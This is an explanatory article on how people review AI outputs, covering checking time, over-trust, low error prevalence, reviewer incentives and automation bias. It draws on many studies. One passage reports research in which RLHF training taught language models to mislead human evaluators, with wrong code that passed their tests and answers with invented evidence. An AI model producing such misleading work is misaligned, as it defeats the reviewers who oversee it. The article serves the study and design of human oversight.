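Reviewers who trust the AI too much check too little. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time, they will check for 0.8 minutes and let through errors in 8.5% of drafts. They save about 12 minutes per draft, including time not spent on repairs, but later lose about 46 minutes to the extra errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is loses only 7 minutes. Any productivity measure that only counts time up to approval will therefore make the over-trusting reviewer look like the best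 one.

Knowing q well enough to stop checking is hard. Lijo calculates that being 95% confident the AI error rate is below 0.85% requires checking 352 drafts of that kind and finding them all correct.

### Where the result fails

The calculation assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, that every repair is sound, and that the reviewer fixes the checking time in advance. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, the share of errors that escape is no longer constant. It is 0.84% at an AI error rate of 2% and 0.60% at 30%, so slightly more errors escape when the AI is better. With other detection curves, the answer no longer contains a logarithm. Lijo proves that over-trust can never make the work slower or more accurate under any detection curve, but the exact losses depend on the curve.

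The formula also implies that a reviewer with enough time will find every error, which is false when the reviewer can't recognise some of them. An accountant who doesn't know a tax rule won't notice that a total breaks it, even after an hour. If reviewers can't recognise a fifth of the errors, their catch rate levels off at 80%, and raising it further takes training rather than more time. In other tasks, such as checking a brief with nine figures, a reviewer can look up all nine and need not miss any errors.

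Lijo's calculation also leaves out false alarms. Extra time gives a reviewer more chances to "correct" something that was right. Suppose that for each minute spent per item, the reviewer wrongly changes one in 1,000 correct items. If κ is 5 minutes and the AI error rate is 1%, the number of wrong items is lowest after about 3.5 minutes per item, and every minute after that adds more errors than it removes.

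Lijo tested two of the predictions, but only on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that could check up to nine figures in each financial brief. With budgets of one, three and nine lookups, it caught 32%, 48% and 100% of planted errors. The best-fitting exponential curve gives 28%, 62% and 95%, a loose fit but slightly better than a straight line. The theory also predicts that a reviewer choosing its own budget will check gradually more as the stated error rate rises. The model did check more, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything.

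The evidence for the prediction about over-trust was stronger. In one set of briefs, 30% contained an error. When Lijo told the AI reviewer the true rate, it missed no errors. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the missed errors all came from making fewer lookups. The prompt stated the price of each lookup and each missed error, which human reviewers seldom know, so the experiment can't show that people would behave this way.

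### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best evidence about people comes from outside AI. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied over a million US patent applications decided between 2002 and 2012. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including the search for earlier inventions. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the allotted hours by roughly 10% to 15%, because the Patent Office expects senior staff to work faster.

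Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their promotions. Some pay rises didn't change the time allowed for each application, and promotions didn't come at fixed intervals, so they could separate the effect of less time from the effect of more experience. The office also assigns most applications within a technical field at random, so promoted examiners weren't simply getting better applications.

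With less time, examiners searched less, made fewer of the objections that take longest to prepare, and granted more patents. Going from the lowest grade in the comparison to the highest roughly halved the hours examiners had and raised the grant rate by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The inventors of these patents also succeeded less often at the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. This suggests many of the extra grants were mistakes.

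Rushed examiners seem to err mostly by granting applications they should have rejected. According to the legal review site Jotwell, their rejections were no more likely than others to end in an appeal. US law explains much of this, since an examiner who can't state a reason for rejecting an application has to grant it. Many checks on AI outputs work the same way, because the output stands unless the reviewer objects. In those checks, a lack of time would probably lower the catch rate without raising the false-alarm rate.

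The size of the effect offers a rough test of the search formula. The reported percentages imply a baseline grant rate of about 67%, so examiners rejected about a third of applications. If that was the rate before the hours fell, and every rejection was justified, halving the time reduced their catches by between 30% and 58%. Under the formula, halving the time can't reduce catches by more than half, because the second half of a search is less productive than the first. The lower estimate fits the formula if the catch rate fell from about 82% to 57%. The upper estimate would require another factor, such as a fixed number of hours to understand the invention, which would act like the half-minute it takes to open an item.

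*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* repeats a much rougher estimate from radiology, that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of omission errors by 25%. If that means 25 percentage points, it is close to the fall in detection from 86% to 63% that the formula predicts when search time is cut from ten minutes to five. If it means a quarter more omissions, it is far less than the predicted rise in omissions from 14% to 37%, which would suggest that radiologists miss many findings for reasons other than a lack of time.

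### When the same minutes catch fewer errors

The value of κ depends on the errors as well as the reviewer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and compared the output of small language models before and after this training.

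| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewards specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, rewards from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%, though the evaluators made no less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. If only time limited them, κ for the questions in the first row roughly doubled, from 3.4 to 7.0 minutes.

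Time probably wasn't the only thing limiting the evaluators. Wen and colleagues describe wrong programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote, and answers with invented evidence. A few more minutes of similar tests might have made the evaluators more confident without revealing the error. The researchers didn't vary the time limits, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a longer check would have helped. The models are also far weaker than current ones, and their errors may have been easier to find.

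A better interface ought to lower κ, and Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to build one for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They asked 12 employees of a technology company to decide whether an AI agent had answered questions correctly. Each person judged four answers with an ordinary log of the agent's steps and four with the new interface, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but people could keep working.

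| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time, errors found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time, errors missed | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Average time, correct answers accepted | 208 seconds | 211 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

For the first row, the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 errors with the ordinary log and the same number with the new interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because false alarms fell from two to none. With the new interface, people found errors about 40 seconds faster but were more confident about the ones they missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green check marks contributed to this confidence, because the interface showed a requirement as met whenever the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

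With 12 participants, even the 40-second effect may be luck, because its confidence interval includes zero. The times also don't fit the search formula well. Reviewers can stop once they find an error but otherwise keep looking until they give up, so those who miss it should take longer. Instead, they took slightly less time with the ordinary log and almost the same time with the new interface. Perhaps people who found an error spent time confirming it, and people who missed one had already found a reason to be satisfied.

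### Experiments with time limits

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time more directly by varying the time limit for the same people. 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they did half of the images under a time limit.

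Time pressure made the experts' unaided estimates worse. AI help reduced that effect, but the experts also relied on the AI more when they were short of time. In about 7% of AI-assisted estimates, an expert whose unaided estimate was on the right side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, so counting only wrong decisions would have missed some of the harm.

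Having more time doesn't always reduce people's reliance on AI, since someone with time to read an AI's argument also has time to be persuaded by it. Rosbach and colleagues cite studies that found less reliance when time was short, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes one in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's. Some researchers still treat it as settled that time pressure increases reliance. To validate a new measure of reliance, *Offloading Score* (2026) gives programmers either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools, on the assumption that a working measure should be higher in the one-hour group.

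*Raising the Stakes* (2025) offers similar evidence. Participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions, as Lijo's calculation predicts, but they also tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong. The second result is tentative because it was only a trend in a small experiment. If it is replicated, it would contradict the idea that higher stakes reduce errors by making people check for longer.

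None of these experiments measured catch rates at several time limits, which a company would need for its own planning. The test isn't complicated. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of planted errors with a two-minute limit and 60% with a four-minute limit, with items assigned to the limits at random. Allowing for errors that they would never recognise, the formula becomes:

s(V) = a(1 − e^(−V/κ))

The two results give a ceiling, a, of 80% and a κ of about 2.9 minutes. Doubling the time limit again, to eight minutes, would raise the catch rate only to 75%. Testing a third limit would show whether the curve fits. Each catch rate should be measured on a few hundred planted errors, because small inaccuracies in the two rates would change the estimated ceiling a lot.

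### What a recorded time measures

Most companies have logs of review times rather than experiments, and the logs are easy to misread. Software usually records when a reviewer opened an item and when they submitted a verdict. If nine items take a minute each and the tenth shows 41 minutes because the reviewer went to lunch, the average is five minutes and the median is one. Removing periods without mouse or keyboard activity helps, but it may also remove time the reviewer spent reading a long page or a paper invoice.

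The time a checker has an item open isn't necessarily time spent reading it. *VERA* (2026), a test of a dashboard for assessing AI systems, reports median times of 30 seconds per question with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files. But it notes that one of its ten participants had times that "measure give-ups rather than reading". A short time can come from an expert who knew where to look or from someone who had stopped trying, and only the catch rate distinguishes them.

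People also spend part of the time finding the material. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared an augmented-reality view, in which people had to look around for their options, with a flat map that showed all of them at once. People took longer with the augmented-reality view. To exclude the initial search, the researchers then started the clock once a participant had found two options. By this measure, people working without AI took about as long to decide with either display. The researchers acknowledge that finding two options is an imperfect sign that deciding has begun.

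When checks have a time limit, the analyst also has to decide how to count unfinished items. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), people had 15 seconds to find a wrong word in an image description, and the software recorded a missing response if they ran out of time. Suppose reviewers find 50 of 100 errors, accept 20 and time out on 30. The catch rate is 71% if the analyst drops the timeouts and 50% if the analyst counts them as misses. The 50% figure is the right one for a workflow in which unreviewed outputs go through.

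Even accurate checking times can't show whether extra time would help, because people spend longer on harder items. Suppose reviewers spend half a minute on easy errors and catch 90% of them, and three minutes on hard errors and catch 50%. Slower checks would have a lower catch rate, although more time might help with both kinds of error. Differences between people can produce the opposite pattern. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people who judged whether content was true were right 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% when they were faster. Careful people may be both slower and better informed, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory.

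### Steering time towards likely errors

Spreading time evenly makes sense only when every item is equally likely to be wrong. Koopman showed that a searcher should otherwise spend each minute where the chance of an undiscovered target is highest. Suppose 20 of the 100 items each have a 30% chance of being wrong and the other 80 each have a 2.5% chance, for a total of eight expected errors. One minute on each item still catches 18% of them. Spending the same 100 minutes on only the 20 suspicious items, five minutes each, catches 47%. The reviewer should move on to the others only after spending 12.4 minutes on each suspicious item, when an undiscovered error becomes equally likely in both groups.

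This works only if somebody can tell which items are suspicious. If the flags are no better than random, spending five minutes on each of the 20 flagged items catches 13% of the errors, as before. The flagged fifth has to contain at least 29% of the errors for this to catch more than spending one minute on every item.

Good guidance can prevent many wasted checks. In a test of *U-Lens* (2026), a tool that helps people manage uncertainty in long AI answers, each participant could check five statements. Participants spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error when they worked without the tool, compared with 0.13 when they used it.

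Another approach is to have a second AI estimate the chance that each label is wrong. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed budget of human review to check either the labels with the highest estimates or a random sample that favours labels with higher estimates. On most of the paper's benchmarks, models trained on the resulting data came within 2 percentage points of models trained on fully human-labelled data, with up to 90% less human work. The paper treats human labels as correct, so the comparison leaves out reviewers' own errors.

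*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), examines two sets of English sentences with translations into formal logic, which researchers use to test language models. Two reviewers with training in logic found wrong translations in 42.5% of 275 FOLIO items and 42% of 100 MALLS items. GPT-4 had written the MALLS translations, and the dataset's creators had declared these 100 items human-checked.

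The researchers then had an AI judge each translation as right, wrong or uncertain, and propose a replacement unless it was right. A reviewer would start with malformed responses and then work through the uncertain, wrong and right verdicts, in that order. The table shows how much of each dataset the reviewer would have to check before 90% of it was correct:

| Method | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
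| Original translations, random order | 76% | 76% |
| New AI translations, random order | 61% | 29% |
| AI verdicts and corrections, suspicious items first | 20% | 5% |

The order of the queue can explain only part of this. Only 58% of the MALLS translations were right to begin with, so a person who corrected 5% of them could raise that to 63% at most. The other 27 points came from the AI's corrections, which nobody had checked. For FOLIO, at least 12 points came from such corrections. The difference between the last two rows suggests that the order still helped, but much of the saving came from replacing old translations with better ones.

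The figures in the table also come from simulations in which the reviewer corrects every error they see. Real reviewers are less reliable. When the two experts cross-checked each other's work, they disagreed on 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items about whether the original translation was correct.

The method suits datasets with many errors. When Brunello and colleagues ran it on a third dataset, whose translations were all correct, the AI's corrections introduced errors into up to 5% of them. On a dataset with an error rate of 2%, automatic corrections could therefore add more errors than they fix, and a company would do better to use the verdicts only to order the queue.

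In FOLIO and MALLS, the AI judged about half of the items "right", and more than 97% of those verdicts were correct. The researchers knew this only because people had already checked every item, so they advise anyone with a new dataset or a new model to test the AI's verdicts on a small sample before skipping the items it passes. The sample has to include some of those items, because a reviewer who sees only the suspicious ones won't find the errors the AI missed.

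## Do reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare?

Reviewers who spend the day checking mostly correct output can miss errors for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. For example, a reviewer might catch 80% of errors in batches where 30% of the fields are wrong, but only 60% in batches where 2% are wrong. This can occur even in the first hour. The *vigilance decrement* is the tendency to miss a larger share of errors as a long session goes on. A reviewer's detection rate might fall from 80% in the morning to 60% by late afternoon, even though the share of errors stays the same all day. Rest breaks should reduce the vigilance decrement but may do little about the prevalence effect.

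### Searching for rare targets

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated the prevalence effect in 2005, using an artificial baggage-screening task in which volunteers could look at each image for as long as they liked. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

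A common explanation is that when targets are rare, searchers need more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects in each image and answered "absent" faster when targets were rare. Some misses also happen because people get used to pressing "absent" and press it by mistake. They can catch these errors if they are allowed to correct their last answer.

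*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where 1% to 30% of the images contained targets with one where about half did. When targets were rare, the criterion c, which measures how much evidence people need before they report a target, rose by 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

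Professionals seem to be affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session:

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
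|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Sensitivity also looks lower in the clinic, but 50 cases of each kind are too few to tell whether it is. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible enough to detect.

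However, the setting changed along with the prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. But a false alarm in a laboratory doesn't lead to a healthy woman being called back for more tests, so radiologists might flag cases more readily there, whatever the share of cancers.

Newly trained airport screeners showed a similar pattern in a study described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. They examined five sets of X-rayed bags, and only the fourth set contained many weapons. They detected a larger share of the weapons in that set than in earlier ones, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may explain part of the gain, since those two sets came last.

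The rarity of a particular kind of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game about airport security. Of the 78 illegal items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a reviewer who reliably catches a model's common mistakes may still miss one that it makes once in 2,000 fields.

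Not every experiment finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. In 2003 David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made no difference to how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases overall. This is consistent with the other results, since a change in criterion doesn't affect this measure. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed as one would expect from a criterion shift.

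### Feedback can enlarge the effect

Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all correct answers are "absent", so people learn from the feedback to expect no target. In experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the prevalence effect disappeared without feedback. In some sorting tasks it reversed, and people began to count borderline cases as targets once clear ones became scarce.

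Most people who check AI outputs don't learn after each item whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how many more errors they would miss when errors are rare. If the reversal carries over, reviewers might start objecting to trivial things as the model improves, and the false-alarm rate would rise just when there are more correct outputs to flag wrongly. The mammography result is a reason not to rely on this, because those radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where they weren't told after each case whether they were right.

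### Long watches

Research on the vigilance decrement goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s studied why radar operators missed signals. In his experiment, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tasks, where the signal is brief, from searches of images that remain in view. A double jump in Mackworth's test is gone in a moment, but a wrong invoice total stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Mackworth's result therefore applies more directly to someone watching an AI agent work in real time than to someone checking a finished document, who can look again after a lapse.

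Lapses of attention may still contribute to the prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed misses of the rare targets mainly to mind wandering. If that is right, the prevalence effect shares a cause with the decline in catch rates over a shift. To separate the two effects, a company needs to compare catch rates at the same point in a shift across batches with different error rates, and at different points in a shift across similar batches.

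### A test with 30% errors and a job with 2%

A planted-error test usually contains a much higher proportion of errors than real work, because a test with a realistic error rate would take too long. The result can therefore overstate how many errors a reviewer catches at work. Suppose the invoice reviewer with a d' of 2.85 always uses the criterion that minimises the total number of wrong fields. According to the signal-detection formulas, that reviewer catches 87% of errors and wrongly flags 4.3% of correct fields in a test where 30% of fields are wrong. At work, where 2% are wrong, the same reviewer catches 52% of errors and wrongly flags 0.3% of correct fields.

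A company that applied the test results to 1,000 ordinary fields would expect the reviewer to miss 3 errors and spoil 42 correct entries. That would leave 45 wrong fields, up from 20 before review, so the company would probably cancel the review. In fact the reviewer would miss about 10 errors and spoil 3 entries, leaving 12 or 13 wrong fields. The test overstated the reviewer's catch rate, but it undervalued the reviewer overall because it overstated the number of spoiled entries by more.

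Real people probably adjust less than this ideal reviewer. The radiologists' criterion shifted by 0.44 between prevalences of 50% and 1%, while the formula gives a shift of nearly 3 if the harm from each kind of mistake stays the same. A company has to measure how far its own team adjusts, preferably with errors about as rare as they are at work. This is expensive because a company that plants errors in 1% of items needs 8,000 items to collect the 80 planted errors required to estimate a 70% catch rate to within 10 percentage points.

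### False threats in real baggage

Airports test baggage screeners during their ordinary work with *threat-image projection*, in which software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software shows that the threat was fictional and records whether the screener caught it. Supervisors can then measure the catch rate, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would.

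Inserting threats is easier to defend as a way to measure detection than as a way to keep people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce the prevalence effect, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and giving feedback during those bursts, but it also increased false alarms. Occasional inserted threats are a different treatment from these bursts, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

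Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which feedback summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them flag too much. Professionals may also object to being tested with fictional cases. The idea of inserting fictional patients is unpopular among academic radiologists, according to *can radiologists learn from airport baggage screening*.

For AI outputs, threat-image projection would mean planting a few errors in each day's work. If 1% of the model's entries are wrong and the company plants errors in another 1%, reviewers see twice as many errors as before. The catch rate is then measured on work with planted errors, and it may fall if the company stops planting them.

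### Programmers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI agent makes a mistake with no outward sign. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent wrote correct code on two tasks, code that visibly failed on two, and code with a silent defect on two. The silently defective code passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement, for example by ignoring refunds in a billing total. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

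Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Few of the misses came from relying on the automatic checks alone, since participants did some further checking in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a wrong total from a test they had written. In five of those 35, they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

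A manager who asks reviewers how sure they are would learn little about what they missed. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 unresolved cases. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, they resolved 51% of silent defects in the next three, up from 28%, but their confidence didn't noticeably fall.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The extra time could have gone to careful checking or to repairing the defect, so the gap doesn't show that people who missed a defect would have found it with five more minutes. Results also varied widely by task, with participants resolving 75% of the silent defects in the billing task and 8% in another.

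In the result closest to the prevalence effect, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that directly followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this finding suggestive. One correct task may have been enough to restore participants' trust, but the 11 cases came from only six people. If those six had resolved one more defect, a standard test would no longer find a significant difference. The 95% confidence intervals, which treat the cases as independent, are 29% to 71% directly after a failure and 0.2% to 41% when a correct task intervened. Across all the sequences, participants did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

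The agent was wrong in four of the six tasks, so the experiment did not test rare errors. The catch rate was below 40% even though participants had good reason to expect mistakes.

### Paying for attention

Even reviewers who can stay attentive may not find it worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that keeping a supervisor attentive costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

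For example, suppose a proper check takes effort that the reviewer values at €0.50 and has a 70% chance of catching an error. The company can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for every entry that ends up correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by only 7 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least €7.14 to make the check worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the minimum bonus rises to about €71, and the company pays it on almost every entry because almost every entry would be correct without a check.

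Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/q, where q is the AI error rate. More elaborate schemes based only on accuracy also require higher pay as errors become rarer, although the proven minimum for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/q.

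Bastani and Cachon's proof assumes that reviewers know the AI error rate, care only about money and effort, and can never be paid less than zero. The last assumption matters a great deal. If the company could fine the reviewer €71 for each error that gets through, a wage of €0.71 per entry would cover both the effort and the expected fines, even at an AI error rate of 1%. Few people would accept such a contract, but the threat of losing a job or a licence works in a similar way. Many reviewers also take pride in their work. Wharton's summary of the research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, says that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but that doesn't follow from a model of purely self-interested workers.

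The summary concludes that a rational company might accept occasional failures without any review, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers for those they correct. If 5% of entries contain a planted error, a bonus of €14.29 for each one corrected gives the reviewer the same incentive, at a cost of €0.50 per entry, however accurate the AI is. This works only if planted errors look like natural ones. The model leaves out false alarms, so a real scheme would also have to discourage needless changes.

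### Changing only the AI error rate

None of the human experiments described so far varied the AI's error rate while keeping everything else the same. To do that, researchers would give two groups the same interface and the same errors, and change only the number of correct outputs mixed in with them. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50% would take about 93 errors per group, even if every verdict were independent. The group seeing a 30% error rate would have to check about 310 items, and the group seeing a 2% error rate about 4,650.

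Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which is sensible if confident predictions are usually right. They reported effort and overall accuracy, so their results don't show how many more of the AI's confident mistakes people missed. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers may respond to a mistaken idea of how good the AI is, in which case a better model would change their checking only once they noticed the improvement.

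The best policy in the study by Agarwal and colleagues was to accept the AI's confident predictions automatically and give people the uncertain ones. This also makes errors more common among the items people review. In the earlier example with eight expected errors in 100 items, a reviewer who sees only the 20 suspicious items can expect six errors, a rate of 30% instead of 8%. The other two expected errors are among the 80 items that nobody checks.

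## What changes when the reviewer sees the AI's answer?

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer, "€1,840", before opening the invoice may judge the invoice differently from one who reads the invoice first. One possible cause is anchoring, the pull of an answer already seen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara note in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) that this pull is especially strong when the answer is plausible. Another possible cause is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

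Anchoring on an answer and deferring to an AI both make reviewers miss errors, but an anchored reviewer would also miss them if a colleague had supplied the answer. An experiment can therefore separate the two by telling some reviewers that a wrong answer came from a person and others that the same answer came from an AI.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran such an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list stating which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was 3 points too harsh. For the others, only one was right and the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was 3 points too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either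 a colleague or an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

| Average distance from the fair mark | 5 attributed to a colleague | 5 attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 was too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| The 5 was too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks they found no significant difference, but the confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so the label could have increased the distance by as much there. A combined analysis found a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases, which supports their conclusion that teachers defer to an AI more when it is strict.

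Most of the distance from the fair mark was there even without the AI label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh 5 were still 1.4 points off, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Anchoring would produce this result, but no group marked the exercise without a suggested 5, so some of the distance may come from teachers' own marking habits. It also isn't clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues argue that a strict AI seemed more competent. However, teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether its mark was harsh or lenient, and they gave those ratings only after marking.

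### Accuracy where the AI is right and where it is wrong

A reviewer's overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = q × (accuracy where the AI is wrong) + (1 − q) × (accuracy where the AI is right)

Seeing the AI's answer tends to lower the reviewer's accuracy where the AI is wrong and raise it where the AI is right, so average accuracy can stay the same while the reviewer corrects far fewer errors. If the reviewer's answer is final, accuracy where the AI is wrong equals sr in the remaining-error formula, and accuracy where the AI is right equals 1 − fh.

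Shi and colleagues ran the largest test of this. Committees of three crowd workers answered 3,957 questions about AI behaviour, facts and reasoning under each of three conditions, giving 35,613 judgements from 416 people. In the first condition, they worked without help. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short justification, without showing how confident it was. In the third, Google's Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person, who could also edit Gemini's answers.

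The researchers then compared the committees' answers with those Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Condition | Overall accuracy | Where the model was wrong | Where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76.3% |
| Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 83.6% |
| No help (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | 36.2% | 77.6% |
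| Gemini's pre-filled subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89.1% |

Sonnet's help changed the committees' overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, but they corrected fewer of its errors. Of the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet alone got wrong, committees answered about 500 correctly without its help and 280 with it. They made up for most of this loss by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right. A committee that always copied Sonnet would have corrected none of its errors but scored 65.3%, higher than the committees scored with or without its help.

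Fewer corrections also limit how much combining people with the model can improve accuracy. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided committee would be right 78.0% of the time. That maximum falls to about 72% when the committees have seen Sonnet's suggestions.

Low accuracy where the AI is wrong doesn't by itself prove automation bias. In the table, even without AI on the screen, committees were right about twice as often on the questions Sonnet got right as on those it got wrong, presumably because some questions are hard for everyone. The sign of automation bias or anchoring is that accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when committees saw its answer. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and others, moderately experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 81.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong.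 If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, part of that gap would have appeared without the AI.

### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues recruited people separately for each of the three conditions, so they can't show that assignment was random. Some groups were also small. For example, only 11 people made all the unaided judgements on 640 household-robot tasks, while 43 worked on the same tasks with Gemini's subtasks. Some of the difference in results between conditions may therefore come from who was in each group.

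Less careful or less able people should do worse whether the model is right or wrong. But people who saw the AI's help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right. People who deferred to the model would show this pattern, whereas pre-existing differences between the groups would have to be unusual to produce it.

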